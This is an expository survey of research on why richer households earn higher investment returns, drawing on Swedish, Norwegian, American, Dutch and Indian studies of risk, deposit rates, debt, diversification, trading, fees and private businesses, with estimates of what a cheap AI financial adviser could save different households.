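The best way to isolate the effect of wealth would be to give large sums to people at random. Briggs, Cesarini and colleagues, in *Financial Windfalls, Portfolio Allocations, and Risk Preferences*, came close to this by studying three Swedish lotteries between 2000 and 2007. They compared players who had the same chance of winning each prize and who already owned shares or mutual funds. Most prizes were small:

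| Prize after tax | Number |
|---|---|
| Up to $1,000 | 30,345 |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | 478 |
| $10,000 to $100,000 | 801 |
| $100,000 to $250,000 | 202 |
| Over $250,000 | 51 |

A further 18,078 players in the comparison won nothing.

Lottery winners put a smaller share of their savings into risky assets, whereas scale dependence would predict a larger share. Before the lottery, players held about 41% of their financial wealth in shares and mutual funds. Winning $100,000 lowered that share by 4.8 percentage points within the year, and the reduction lasted for at least four years. At the Swedish equity premium of about 8.7 points, the change would lower the expected return on financial wealth by about 0.4 points.

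For each $100 won, winners' bank balances were $24 higher at the end of the first year, but only $8 to $12 higher in later years. They bought some shares, but put more of the money into bonds and other low-risk investments.

Briggs and colleagues explain this with future pay. A steady salary is a fairly safe asset that its owner can't sell, so a worker can afford to take more risk with savings. In a simple version of their model:

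Share of savings in risky assets = (1 + future pay ÷ savings) × share for someone with no future pay

In the Merton–Samuelson model, an investor with a risk aversion of 3 and no future pay would put 42% of savings into shares. If future pay is worth as much as savings, the share rises to 83%. If a prize then doubles the savings, the share falls to about 63%, although the investor is no more afraid of risk. As this explanation predicts, winners who received their prizes in monthly installments, which work like extra pay, did not cut their risky share in the first years.

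The result conflicts with an earlier study of Swedish twins by Laurent Calvet and Paolo Sodini, who found that greater wealth led people to take more risk. Random prizes give stronger evidence of cause, because a twin may have become richer by taking more risk.

But the lottery study can't show how having a large fortune affects returns. Its data exclude private businesses, and, as Bach and colleagues point out, lotteries move too few people into the top 1% to test the effect of being that rich. The study also excludes players who owned no shares before they won. A prize could only have raised their risky share, so the results miss one way wealth might increase returns.

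### Returns before and after 1980

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the past few decades, when interest rates mostly fell. *Scale-Dependent Returns or Dynamics of the Interest Rate?* (Hayati, 2025) uses American surveys going back to 1949 to compare households with similar mixes of assets. After 1980, a household with ten times as much wealth as another earned about 0.6 percentage points more a year, but before 1980 it earned about 0.3 points less.

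Hayati proposes that richer households earn higher returns because they own assets whose prices respond more strongly to interest rates. If rates fall by one percentage point, a bond with a duration of 15 years gains about 15%, while one with a duration of 5 years gains about 5%. When rates rise, the first bond loses more. Part of the recent advantage of the rich could therefore come from a long fall in rates that may not happen again.

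These results are preliminary, and the reversal applies mainly to households with similar portfolios. When Hayati did not control for year or asset mix, returns rose with wealth in both periods.

### How much each explanation accounts for

Bach and colleagues divide the variation in expected returns most directly. For gross wealth, they attribute 33% to scale, 22% to type and 45% to temporary factors. For net worth, the shares are 7%, 16% and 77%. Scale therefore matters more than type only when debt is left out. Both figures for type are probably too low, because they count only traits that twins have in common.

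The evidence that wealth itself raises returns is strongest for the choice of assets, since richer twins hold riskier portfolios than their poorer siblings. The evidence that larger fortunes earn more on the same asset is weak, except for bank deposits. Investors' own traits matter most in running private businesses and in borrowing at low interest rates, and an adviser could help far more with borrowing than with running a business.

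Comparing investors by education gives a rough idea of how much financial knowledge alone raises returns. In Norway, people with a college degree in economics or business earned about 0.7 percentage points a year more than high school graduates with the same wealth and similar portfolios. Some of that difference may come from the abilities of people who choose such degrees, so what an adviser could teach would probably raise returns by less.

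## Higher returns as payment for bearing risk

Richer households put more of their wealth into shares, commercial property and private companies, which earn a risk premium. To see how much of the gap in returns this explains, economists estimate what each household's portfolio would earn if its owner had no skill, then compare that with its actual return. Bach and colleagues found that risk explained almost all of the gap in Sweden, while Fagereng and colleagues found that it left a good deal unexplained in Norway. An AI adviser could easily move a client into riskier assets, but the client would be no more able to afford the losses.

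### The Swedish calculation

The simplest version of the calculation depends only on how much of a household's wealth is in risky assets, which here means shares and mutual funds, commercial property and private companies. In an early version of the Swedish study, summarized on VoxEU, these assets made up 21% of wealth for the median household, 62% between the 99th and 99.5th percentiles of net worth, and 95% for the top 0.01%. If risky assets earn 5 percentage points a year more than government bills, they add about 1.1 points to the median household's return (0.21 × 5), 3.1 points for the second group and 4.8 points for the top group. The richest households would then earn 3.7 points more than the median household without picking better investments.

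This version leaves out homes and pensions, which also earn more than bills, and it treats all risky assets alike. The published study multiplies each asset's sensitivity to broad markets by the long-run premiums of those markets. Besides share and house prices, its benchmarks include the value factor, which measures how much companies with a low price relative to their accounting value outperform expensive ones. For example, the Swedish stock market's premium was 8.7 points and the value factor's was 4.7. A share with a sensitivity of 0.8 to the Swedish market and 0.3 to the value factor therefore has an expected return of 0.8 × 8.7 + 0.3 × 4.7, or about 8.4 points above bills.

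Private companies have no market price to track, so the researchers gave each one the risks of listed companies with similar size, profitability, physical assets and foreign business. They then added up each household's assets. The table does this roughly for two groups, multiplying the share of gross wealth in each asset by its expected return above bills:

| Asset | 40th to 50th percentile | Top 0.01% |
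|---|---|---|
| Cash | 12% × 0 = 0 | 3% × 0 = 0 |
| Pensions | 49% × 3.5 = 1.7 | 0.4% × 3.5 = 0.0 |
| Homes | 29% × 4.6 = 1.3 | 2% × 5.8 = 0.1 |
| Shares, commercial property and private companies | 10% × 6.4 = 0.6 | 95% × 8.4 = 8.0 |
| Total, in percentage points | 3.6 | 8.1 |

The totals are close to the 3.6 and 7.9 points that Bach and colleagues calculated asset by asset. Risky assets make up about 10% of the median household's wealth here, instead of 21%, because counting pensions roughly doubles the household's total wealth.

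These expected returns assume that nobody has any skill, so the last step is to test that assumption against what households earned from 2001 to 2008. The "predicted" column shows what each group's risks would have earned in those particular years. All figures are annual returns on gross wealth above the bill rate, in percentage points:

| Position by net worth | Realized | Predicted from risk | Difference |
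|---|---|---|---|
| 40th to 50th percentile | 1.35 | 1.19 | 0.16 |
| 90th to 95th percentile | 3.59 | 3.61 | −0.03 |
| 99th to 99.5th percentile | 3.21 | 3.12 | 0.09 |
| Top 0.01% | 2.21 | 2.23 | −0.02 |

The difference, called alpha, is close to zero for every group. The largest alpha was 0.29 points, for households between the 20th and 30th percentiles. The top 0.01% earned less than households at the 90th percentile because the period included two stock market crashes, and the richest households were the most exposed to them.

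The results for financial wealth alone are similar. The top 0.01% could expect 3.6 points more than the median household, and about two-thirds of that came from keeping 60% of their financial wealth in risky assets instead of 20%. The rest came from choosing riskier shares and funds. The richest group beat its predicted return by about half a point a year, but luck could easily produce a difference of that size over eight years. The test is therefore better at ruling out a large talent for picking shares than a small one.

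Bach and colleagues repeated the analysis with 28 years of returns from American charitable foundations. Foundations worth between $100,000 and $1 million earned 3.0 percentage points a year more than the risk-free rate and had a beta of 0.39. Those worth more than $5 billion earned 4.3 points more, with a beta of 0.55. Dividing each excess return by its beta gives 7.7 points for the small foundations and 7.8 for the large ones, so both earned nearly the same reward for each unit of market risk. The large foundations can presumably afford good managers, but their higher returns came from taking more market risk.

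### The Norwegian reply

Fagereng and colleagues agree that risk matters but argue that it can't explain everything. Better-educated investors earn higher returns, and people earn different interest rates on insured deposits, neither of which looks like a reward for risk. Investors with an economics or business degree have a 0.7-point advantage in returns over high school graduates. If both saved the same amount every year for 40 years, the investor with the degree would have about 25% more at retirement.

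The Norwegian researchers also compared people whose returns on financial wealth had been equally volatile from 2005 to 2015. Those who were richer in 2004 still earned more. This is weaker evidence of skill than it seems, because only part of a portfolio's volatility earns a premium. Suppose the premium on shares is 5 points. An investor with everything in an index fund that has 20% volatility and a beta of 1 can expect a premium of 5 points. Another investor keeps half in cash and half in a single share with 40% volatility and a beta of 1. This portfolio also has 20% volatility, but its expected premium is only 2.5 points. If richer people are better diversified, they will earn more at the same volatility without any talent for choosing investments.

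### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the disagreement concerns private companies, which dominate the largest fortunes in both countries. The main Norwegian measure divides a company's profit by its value for tax purposes. The Swedish researchers instead used the prices of listed companies in the same industry to estimate what each private company would sell for.

Suppose a company has no debt, pays out its whole profit of $100,000 a year, and has assets valued at $1 million both in its accounts and by the tax office. Under the Norwegian method, its return is 10% every year. The Swedish return also depends on the stock market. If listed companies in the industry fall from 1.5 to 1.2 times their accounting value, the company's estimated value falls from $1.5 million to $1.2 million, and its return for the year is −13%. If prices recover the next year, the return is 33%. The steady, high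 Norwegian return could look like skill, while the Swedish return moves with the market and so looks like payment for risk. When Bach and colleagues applied the Norwegian approach to their own data, Swedish returns did become less sensitive to the market.

The studies also treat bank accounts differently. If an account with $10,000 pays 0.5% when government bills pay 2.5%, the Norwegian measure counts the $50 of interest. The Swedish one counts $250, on the assumption that the customer receives the other $200 as free services, such as payments and cash machines. This removes any difference in measured returns between people who find accounts with good rates and people who don't. Fagereng and colleagues object that Norwegian banks charge for such services separately, and that some customers earn more than the rate at which banks lend to one another, which would mean the services had a negative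 value.

A third difference is between realized and expected returns. Over 11 years, the average annual return on a portfolio with 20% volatility typically differs from its long-run average by about 6 percentage points, so one person's record is weak evidence of their skill. Expected returns avoid this noise but leave out gains from good timing. The Swedish test for alpha also compares the averages of large groups. If half the rich beat the market by 2 points and the other half trail it by 2 points, their average alpha is zero even though some of them are skilled.

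Finally, Norwegians own few listed shares. From 1995 to 2018, households directly held shares and funds worth an average of 7.6% of GDP in Norway and 34.3% in Sweden. At every level of net worth, Norwegians keep only about 2% to 4% of their gross wealth in listed shares, mutual funds and foreign assets. With a premium of 5 points, that 2-point difference could explain about 0.1 points of the gap in returns between rich and poor. Stock market risk is therefore bound to explain less of the gap in Norway than in Sweden, however skilled Norwegian investors are.

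Fagereng and colleagues checked how much these choices affected their results. When they used stock market prices to value private companies, returns rose with wealth almost as before, though less steeply at the very top. When they assumed everyone earned the same interest rate on deposits, the gap in returns on financial wealth shrank a lot, but the gap in returns on net worth hardly changed. Persistent differences between individuals remained large in both cases, so measurement alone does not explain them.

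The Swedish evidence that higher returns are payment for risk is strongest for listed shares and funds. The Norwegian data largely support that explanation there, since knowing who the investor is adds almost nothing to predictions of returns on financial wealth. The Norwegian evidence against it is strongest for deposits and borrowing, where some people get better terms without taking more risk. The question remains open for private companies, because the Swedish study assumes that they carry the same risks as similar listed firms and the Norwegian study relies on tax values that may be too low.

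American data on clients of wealth managers fall between the two. Balloch and Richers found that the share of risky assets rose only from 70% in the smallest portfolios to 80% in the largest. The Sharpe ratio rose by 0.02 with each tenfold increase in wealth, which adds about 0.2 percentage points to the annual return of a portfolio with 10% volatility. Richer investors did not pick private funds and similar assets with better returns for their risk, but they spread their money over more of them.

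### What a higher return is worth

If risk explains most of the gap, poorer households could close much of it by buying more shares. That would raise their expected returns, but it would not necessarily make them better off. In the Merton–Samuelson model, an investor would be equally happy with a risky portfolio or with a safe return of:

Expected return − ½ × risk aversion × variance

The table applies this to the Swedish risky shares, together with 0% and 42%. It assumes that bills pay 1% and that shares have a premium of 5 points and volatility of 20%:

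| Share of savings in shares | Expected return | Equivalent safe return, risk aversion of 3 | Equivalent safe return, risk aversion of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 21% | 2.1% | 1.8% | 1.5% |
| 42% | 3.1% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 62% | 4.1% | 1.8% | −0.5% |
| 95% | 5.8% | 0.3% | −5.1% |

For the more cautious investor, holding 21% of savings in the market is best. Moving to 62% would raise the expected return by about 2 points a year, but the added risk would leave this investor as badly off as if a safe return had fallen by 2 points. With $20,000 of savings, a market fall of 52%, like the one in Oslo in 2008, would cost about $2,200 at the lower share and $6,400 at the higher one.

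The less cautious investor loses out by owning no shares. Raising their shareholding from 0% to 42% of the portfolio increases the expected return by 2.1 points, which is worth as much to them as about 1 extra point of safe return. Even for someone who chooses exactly the right amount of risk, half of the extra return only makes up for the risk.

The richest Swedes receive a poor reward for the risk they take. Their expected return is more than twice the median household's, but their volatility is almost four times as high, at 31.5% compared with 8.2%. About two-thirds of the variance of their returns is idiosyncratic, mostly because they own a few private companies, and standard theory says idiosyncratic risk earns no premium. After allowing for volatility, Bach and colleagues estimate that the wealth of the top 0.01% should compound at 2.9 percentage points above the bill rate, slightly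 less than the 3.1 points for the median household. Households between the 99th and 99.5th percentiles do better than both, at 4.6 points.

A riskier mix of assets can also earn less than a safer one for decades. Hayati (2025), in *Scale-Dependent Returns and the Interest Rate*, a later version of the paper on American surveys, reports that the richest tenth earned 1.4 points a year less than everyone else before 1980 and 1.7 points more afterwards. Hayati again attributes the reversal to interest rates, which rose in the first period and fell in the second. The calculation gives every owner of an asset type the same capital gain, so it reveals little about investors' skill.

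### Why poorer households take less risk

In the basic Merton–Samuelson model, investors should keep a constant share of their portfolios in risky assets, regardless of age or wealth, according to the Center for Retirement Research's *Why Do Desired Stock Allocations Differ from Actual Holdings?* The model also implies that anyone who expects shares to return more than safe assets should own some, yet 62% of Norwegian adults own no listed shares or mutual funds.

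The rule doesn't distinguish between risk tolerance, which is how willing someone is to accept losses, and capacity for loss, which is how much they can lose before they have to give up something essential. Someone who is calm about a market crash may still be unable to absorb the losses.

The need for ready cash is the clearest example. A household that spends $2,500 a month and wants three months of expenses in the bank needs $7,500. If it has $8,000 in savings, it can invest 6% of that, but with $200,000 it could invest 96%. In Sweden, cash makes up about half the gross wealth of the poorest fifth of households. Holding that much cash may be sensible for many of them, though an adviser could still help them find an account that pays more.

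Relative risk aversion, which measures how much people dislike losing a given percentage of their wealth, may also fall as they get richer. One reason is that everyone has some spending they can't cut. Suppose a household keeps $20,000 safe to cover such spending and invests 42% of the rest in shares. It would have 14% of its savings in shares if it had $30,000, and 39% if it had $300,000. Bach and colleagues consider their results consistent with falling risk aversion, although Swedish lottery winners reduced their share of risky assets. An adviser can explain the odds of a loss, but the household would still need safe savings for the spending it can't cut.

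Insecure income has a similar effect. Suppose a worker has $50,000 of savings and future pay worth $200,000 today. The worker wants 42% of the total, or about $105,000, to move with the stock market. If the pay is safe, the worker can put all the savings into shares. If the pay is as risky as a portfolio with half its money in shares, it already provides $100,000 of exposure, so the worker would put only about $5,000, or 10% of savings, into shares.

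This can't be the whole explanation, because Hayati finds that the labor income of the richest tenth of Americans is much more sensitive to economic growth than other people's. Rich households can probably bear more investment risk because they can live off their savings when their income falls, while poor ones may have to sell investments at a low price or borrow at a high rate.

Fixed costs are another obstacle to owning shares, and they have little to do with capacity for loss. Opening an account, learning how funds work and filling in tax forms takes about as much effort for a small investment as for a large one. Suppose this costs $100 a year in time and fees. For the investor with a risk aversion of 3, owning shares is worth about 1% of savings a year, which covers this cost only if they have at least about $10,000 in savings. An AI adviser that cut the cost to $10 would lower that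 threshold to about $1,000.

Mistrust can keep even people with plenty to invest out of the stock market. If shares return 6% on average but someone sees a 5% chance each year that a broker will steal everything, their expected return falls to about 0.7%, less than the 1% on bills. Accurate information about how regulators protect customers' accounts could change that belief, if they trust the adviser who supplies it.

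Bender, Choi and colleagues (2020) surveyed 2,484 Americans with at least $1 million to invest and found that their beliefs about markets and the economy were similar to those of the average household. These investors were less influenced than the average household by discomfort with the stock market, financial constraints and worries about labor income. Professional advice was among the strongest influences on how much they invested in shares. These explanations are self-reported, but they suggest that discomfort and tight finances both keep ordinary households out of the market, and that advice can do more about discomfort than about tight finances.

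A questionnaire about attitudes to risk could easily miss the difference between two people who own no shares and both say they could tolerate a market fall. One has $60,000 of savings and a secure job but has never learned how to invest. If this person has a risk aversion of 3, moving 42% of the savings into an index fund would be worth around $600 a year after allowing for the risk. The other has $4,000 and a temporary contract. Following the same advice would raise this person's expected income by about $84 a year, but a recession could take away the job just as the shares lost half their value.

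## Fees, idle cash, costly debt and poor diversification

An investor who moves money from a bank account into shares can expect a higher return, but only by taking more risk. Moving the same money to a bank that pays more interest raises the return without adding risk, as long as the government insures both accounts. High fees, expensive loans and needless trading also cost money without raising the expected return, and owning shares in only two or three companies adds risk without raising it. An AI adviser could help with all of these problems, even for clients who can't afford large losses. Whether that would narrow the gap between rich and poor depends on who has these problems now and how much of their wealth is affected.

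### Cash that earns too little

Banks pay different rates for nearly the same service, and many customers never compare them. Fagereng and colleagues describe banks that attract savers with a high introductory rate, then lower it once they have settled in. In the Norwegian records of insured deposits, persistent differences between people have a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points a year after allowing for the bank and the size of the balance. The figure for persistent differences between banks is 0.9 points.

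The 2.6-point figure probably overstates what savers could gain, because the records show each balance only at the end of the year. If someone keeps $10,000 in an account for most of the year but only $5,000 at each year-end, interest of $200 looks like a rate of 4% when it is about 2%. Some banks may also pay more to customers who are profitable in other ways, such as those with a large mortgage. When Fagereng and colleagues accounted for each person's loans and net worth, knowing who the customer was still raised the share of variation explained from 41% to 51%.

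*Financial literacy and savings account returns* (Deuflhard, Georgarakos and Inderst, 2015) avoids the problem of year-end balances by using the advertised rate on each account. It matches the names and balances of 1,410 savings accounts in the Dutch central bank's household survey with the rates that banks paid in the last week of 2004. Households with between €2,500 and €3,500 in an account earned rates from 1% to 4%.

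Larger balances earned more, partly because banks offered better terms on them. But people with large balances also chose better accounts:

| Balance | Average rate on accounts that banks offered | Average rate on accounts that households held |
|---|---|---|
| Up to €1,000 | 2.38% | 2.05% |
| €2,500 to €3,500 | 2.44% | 2.20% |
| €10,000 to €25,000 | 2.59% | 2.52% |
| Over €45,000 | 2.65% | 2.83% |

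The offered rate rises by 0.27 percentage points from the smallest balances to the largest, while the rate households earned rises by 0.78. Roughly two-thirds of large savers' advantage therefore came from their choice of account, which an adviser could change. Once Deuflhard and colleagues controlled for balance and financial knowledge, a household's other wealth made no significant difference.

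The survey also tested people's knowledge of investing. Those who scored one standard deviation higher earned about 0.13 points more interest, or about 0.29 points more after a correction for lucky guesses and other errors in the test. The correction uses how much economics each person had studied and how their oldest sibling was doing financially, and assumes that these affect interest only through financial knowledge. General education made no significant difference.

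About half of the link with financial knowledge came from using online accounts, which paid over 1.3 percentage points more than similar accounts at the same bank. For a household with the median savings of €8,000, that is about €100 a year. Online banking was less common in 2004 than it is now, so this mistake may have become rarer.

If AI advisers sent everyone to the best account, banks would probably change their rates. Deuflhard and colleagues point out that banks can keep paying low rates only because some customers don't compare them, and suggest that offers could improve for everyone if more customers did. But banks might cut their best rates if profits from inattentive customers now help pay for them.

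Better interest rates matter most to people who own little besides cash. Someone near the Norwegian medians has about $14,000 in safe financial assets and $294,000 in total assets, so an extra percentage point of interest would raise the return on total assets by only 0.05 points. In the second-lowest tenth of net worth, safe assets make up 78% of total assets, and the same extra point would add almost 0.8 points.

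### Expensive debt

Paying off a loan earns a guaranteed return equal to its interest rate. In Norway, student loans cost an average of 0.8% a year after inflation, the same as the return on safe financial assets, while consumer debt cost 9.6%. At those rates, someone who keeps $5,000 in the bank while owing $5,000 of consumer debt loses $440 a year. They may need some of that cash for emergencies, but an adviser could help them decide how much.

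Norwegians with the most negative net worth pay fairly low interest rates because they mostly have mortgages and other long-term loans, where the lender can take the house if the borrower stops paying. The average real rate rises to as much as 7% among people who owe only a little more than they own, since more of their debt is unsecured consumer credit. Among people with positive net worth, the rate falls as they get richer.

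Very few people have large consumer debts. For nine in ten Norwegians, these debts equal at most about 2% of their assets, but for the most indebted 1% they equal about four times their assets or more. Better borrowing could therefore greatly improve the finances of a small group while hardly changing the national average.

A high interest rate can also reflect the risk of default rather than a borrower's mistake. If 5 in every 100 borrowers repay nothing, the lender has to charge the others a little over 5 percentage points more to break even. The average rate on Norwegian consumer debt is high partly by definition, because Fagereng and colleagues classified loans as consumer debt if they came from specialist consumer lenders or had rates that stayed above 10%. An adviser can tell a client which loan to repay first and where to look for a cheaper one, but lenders will still charge more if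 the client is likely to default.

Mortgages may offer larger savings in dollars. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that some homeowners fail to refinance when it would benefit them. Lowering the rate on a $120,000 mortgage by half a percentage point would save $600 in the first year, before any refinancing fees.

### Portfolios with too few companies

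Unlike a fee, poor diversification does not lower a portfolio's average return, but it adds risk that earns no premium. Calvet, Campbell and Sodini (2007), in *Down or Out*, expressed this cost as a "return loss", which is the difference between a portfolio's expected return and the most that an investor could expect for the same volatility:

Return loss = benchmark's Sharpe ratio × portfolio's volatility − portfolio's expected return above the risk-free rate

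They applied it to a sample of 100,000 Swedish households at the end of 2002, using a world share index as the benchmark. From 1983 to 2004, the index beat the risk-free rate by an average of 6.7 percentage points a year, with a volatility of 14.7% and a Sharpe ratio of 0.452.

Swedish households that took a typical amount of risk in their shares and funds had portfolios with a volatility of 19.5% and an average beta of 0.89. A mix of the world index and borrowed money with the same volatility would have an expected return 8.8 points above the risk-free rate (0.452 × 19.5). The households' own portfolios have an expected return 6.0 points above it (0.89 × 6.7), so their return loss is about 2.8 points a year.

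That loss applies only to the risky part of the household's savings. Suppose the household has $12,000 of financial wealth, with $4,300 in shares and funds and the rest in cash. These amounts are close to the Swedish medians. The loss on the whole $12,000 is about 1 percentage point a year. Bhamra and Uppal also put the direct cost of poor diversification in Sweden at about 1% of return a year.

A household that diversified would earn that full extra point only if it bought enough of the world index to keep its savings as volatile as before. If it sold its shares and funds and bought only enough of the index to keep the same market risk, its expected return would stay the same while the volatility of its savings fell from about 7% to 4.7%. The lower volatility would help its wealth compound about 0.1 points a year faster.

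Most Swedes were reasonably well diversified because they owned mutual funds, and many popular funds held foreign shares. More than half of the households that owned shares or funds had a better Sharpe ratio than the Swedish stock market. The losses were large for a minority, including households near the 95th percentile.

Wealthier Swedes lost more to poor diversification on average, because they took more risk, even though they had better Sharpe ratios. For example, a household that loses 3 points on the 30% of its savings in risky assets loses 0.9 points overall, while one that loses 2 points on 80% of its savings loses 1.6. Better diversification would therefore help many rich households at least as much as poorer ones, and might not narrow the gap in Sweden.

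In Sweden, 38% of households owned no shares or funds, and poorer households were more likely to be among them. Calvet and colleagues' estimate of what these households lost by staying out of the market fell by almost half after allowing for how many would have invested badly. An adviser that put them straight into a broad index fund could prevent those mistakes, so good advice would be worth more to them than access to the stock market alone.

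Diversification mattered much more to small investors in India, where people mostly bought individual shares instead of funds. Campbell and colleagues studied a random sample of 200,000 Indian share accounts from 2002 to 2011. The smallest tenth of accounts held shares in an average of 1.6 companies, and the largest tenth in 28.9. Typical monthly volatility was 23.7% for the smallest accounts and 11% for the largest.

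Over these years, small accounts earned higher simple returns than large ones, partly because they held cheap shares in small companies, which did extremely well in India. To remove this luck, the researchers recalculated the returns using the average rewards for such investments around the world over 27 years, and assumed that nobody had any skill. The table shows the results per month, above the rate on government bills:

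| Account size | Average number of companies held | Simple return | Log return (compound growth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest tenth | 1.6 | 0.60% | −1.71% |
| Fifth tenth | 4.8 | 0.48% | −0.42% |
| Largest tenth | 28.9 | 0.47% | −0.14% |

At these growth rates, the smallest accounts would typically fall about 19% behind government bills in a year, accounts in the fifth tenth by size about 5%, and the largest about 2%. The largest accounts also grew faster than the smallest in the returns investors actually earned, but that difference could have been due to chance.

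The smallest accounts are a poor guide to a household's overall finances. Many contained less than $100, and some held only a standard allotment of shares from one new issue. Accounts in the fifth decile better represent ordinary investors, and even these grew about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than the largest accounts.

Differences in returns accounted for 84% of the growth in inequality between Indian share accounts. Slightly more than half of that came from the good or bad luck of undiversified investors, and the rest from the faster growth of larger accounts. A cheap index fund would reduce both, since everyone who owned it would earn the same return.

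### Frequent trading

Every trade costs something, whether through a commission or the spread, which is the difference between a dealer's buying and selling prices. If selling one share and buying another costs 2% of the money involved, an investor who replaces half the portfolio each year loses 1 percentage point of return. Fixed commissions are especially expensive for small investors, since a $30 commission is 3% of a $1,000 trade but 0.03% of a $100,000 one.

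*Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth* (Barber and Odean, 2000), the best-known study of how frequent trading affects investors' returns, followed 66,465 American households with accounts at a discount broker from 1991 to 1996. The average household replaced about 75% of its shares each year and earned 16.4% a year after costs. The households that traded most earned 11.4%, while the market returned 17.9%. Many American brokers have since stopped charging commissions on shares, so trading this often would cost less now.

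People can also lose money by trading at the wrong time, as Norwegian households did around the 2008 crash. Their shortfall on shares was 5.8 percentage points a year. Norwegians who own listed shares or funds keep an average of 5% of their total assets in them, so the shortfall lowered the return on everything they owned by about 0.3 points. The same shortfall would lower the overall return more for someone who keeps most of their savings in shares.

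### Fees for advice and funds

A percentage fee reduces the return by the same amount every year, whether or not the investments do well. If $100,000 earns 5% a year, it grows to about $432,000 in 30 years. With a 1% annual fee, it earns 4% and grows to about $324,000, a quarter less. With a 0.1% fee, it grows to about $420,000.

The same charge is harder to justify for a cautious investor. In the earlier example with a 5-point equity premium, holding the right amount of shares was worth about 1 point of safe return a year to someone with a risk aversion of 3, but only about half a point to someone with a risk aversion of 6. An annual advice fee of 1% of the whole portfolio would take nearly all the benefit from the first investor and leave the second worse off than if they had kept everything in government bills.

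A client who would otherwise own only a few companies might still gain from paying a 1% fee, because diversification could be worth more. But Choukhmane and colleagues cite research showing that human advisers can give poor advice and that some have conflicts of interest, such as earning more by selling a particular product.

Small investors can expect to pay higher percentage fees. If serving a client costs an adviser $1,000 a year, that is 5% of a $20,000 account but 0.1% of a $1 million one. An adviser can respond by charging small clients a higher rate or turning them away.

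There is little evidence on whether the rich pay lower fee rates. Balloch and Richers found that American clients of wealth managers earned similar returns on cash, bonds and listed shares, regardless of their wealth. If the richest clients owned much cheaper funds of the same kind, they should have earned higher returns. Wealthier clients kept a smaller share of their listed shares in funds, so they paid fund expenses on a smaller share of that money.

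This comparison provides little evidence that rich households pay much less for ordinary advice and funds, but the assumption is plausible and the comparison can't rule it out. Fund expenses reduce a fund's return, but advisers may bill their fees separately, so a discount on advice might not appear in the investment returns. The data also leave out the small savers most likely to face high fee rates or to go without advice. The clearest sign that the rich get better terms comes from private funds and similar assets, where the wealthiest clients earned more on the same investment. Lower fees are one possible reason.

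### What robo-advisers changed

Robo-advisers, which use software to put clients into diversified portfolios at low cost, are a partial test of what cheap advice can do. Reher and Sokolinski (2024) studied an American robo-adviser that cut its minimum balance from $5,000 to $500. More middle-class people joined, but poor people did not. The old minimum had kept out some people who wanted the service, but lowering it could not help people with nothing to invest.

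Robo-advice improved diversification and returns relative to risk among people who used it, especially those who had been poorly diversified, according to a study by Rossi and Utkus (2024) summarized in *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The paper also cites a study of employee savings plans in which robo-advice led people to pay more attention to their investments and trade more. The extra trading may have been useful if it corrected a bad portfolio, but it could become another cost if it continued.

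Choukhmane and colleagues report that people have taken up robo-advisers much more slowly than chatbots, and suggest that one reason may be robo-advisers' limited ability to hold a personal conversation. Chatbots can also discuss credit cards and savings accounts, while robo-advisers mainly manage investments. But a robo-adviser can buy and rebalance the portfolio itself, whereas chatbot users usually have to carry out the advice themselves.

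### What a nearly free adviser could save

How much a household could save depends on what it owns and owes. The examples below assume that all three households follow the advice and that banks and lenders do not change their terms in response.

An indebted saver has $8,000 in the bank and $3,000 of consumer debt. The saver uses $3,000 of the cash to repay the debt, which cost 8.8 percentage points more than the cash earned, and moves the remaining $5,000 to an account that pays 1 point more. A homeowner has a $250,000 house, a $120,000 mortgage, $20,000 in the bank and $30,000 in funds. This household earns 1 point more on its cash, refinances at a rate a quarter of a point lower, and cuts its investment fees from 1% to 0.1%. A wealthy household has $5 million and no debt, with $1 million in funds and $100,000 in the bank. It saves the same 0.9 points in fees but earns only half a point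 more on its cash, because people with large savings tend to have better accounts already.

| Yearly saving | Indebted saver | Homeowner | Wealthy household |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net worth | $5,000 | $180,000 | $5,000,000 |
| Higher interest on cash | $50 | $200 | $500 |
| Cheaper or repaid debt | $264 | $300 | $0 |
| Lower investment fees | $0 | $270 | $9,000 |
| Total | $314 | $770 | $9,500 |
| Points of return on net worth | 6.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

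The wealthy household's fee savings are the least certain, since it might already pay less than 1%. Diversification is not in the table because it mainly reduces risk. If the homeowner's $30,000 were in the shares of five companies instead of funds, the homeowner would save less in fees, but spreading the money more widely could make it grow faster even if its expected return stayed the same.

The indebted saver gains the most relative to net worth, but $314 a year is too little to build a fortune. Most of that gain comes from repaying one loan early and would end when the saver would have repaid the loan anyway.

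## Private businesses and access to private deals

Cheaper funds and loans would leave most households a little better off, but wouldn't give them stakes in private companies, which make up most of what the richest households own. Some owners run their company themselves, like a dentist with a practice or the founder of a startup. Others invest in companies that other people run, either directly or through a fund. An AI adviser can't easily turn a saver into a successful founder. It could do more to help people invest in other companies, but only if the law allows them to, they can afford the minimum investment, and the sellers accept them.

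### Returns to running a company

Private businesses are far more concentrated among the rich than other assets are. The table shows the American figures for 2022, which Ebrahimian and Ljungqvist (2026), in *Private Innovation and Wealth Inequality*, took from the Survey of Consumer Finances:

| Position by net worth | Share of all private-business wealth | Private businesses as a share of the group's assets |
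|---|---|---|
| Bottom 90% | 6% | 3% |
| 90th to 95th percentile | 8% | 12% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | 21% | 17% |
| Top 1% | 65% | 40% |

These figures combine companies that people run themselves with stakes in companies that others run. In Balloch and Richers's sample of wealth managers' clients, the typical business owner with less than $10 million had a stake in one private company, while the typical owner with more than $100 million had stakes in four.

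Average returns are a poor guide to what any one owner can expect. Suppose ten people each put $100,000 into a new company. Seven lose their whole investment, two get their money back, and one sells for $1.5 million. Together they turn $1 million into $1.7 million, an average gain of 70%, even though only one of them makes a profit. A survey of rich people would probably include the one who sold and miss the seven who failed. In the Norwegian tax records, even the persistent differences in returns between owners have a standard deviation of about 50 percentage points a year.

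Part of the apparent return on a private business is pay for the owner's work. Suppose a consultant owns a firm worth $500,000 that makes $100,000 a year, and takes no salary. The apparent return is 20%. If the consultant could earn $70,000 doing the same work for someone else, the business itself earned only $30,000, or 6%. Assuming a salary of $60,000 instead gives a return of 8%, and assuming $90,000 gives 2%. For a $50 million company with a profit of $4 million, subtracting a $300,000 salary lowers the return only from 8% to 7.4%. Errors in estimating the owner's pay can therefore distort measured returns much more for small firms than for the largest ones.

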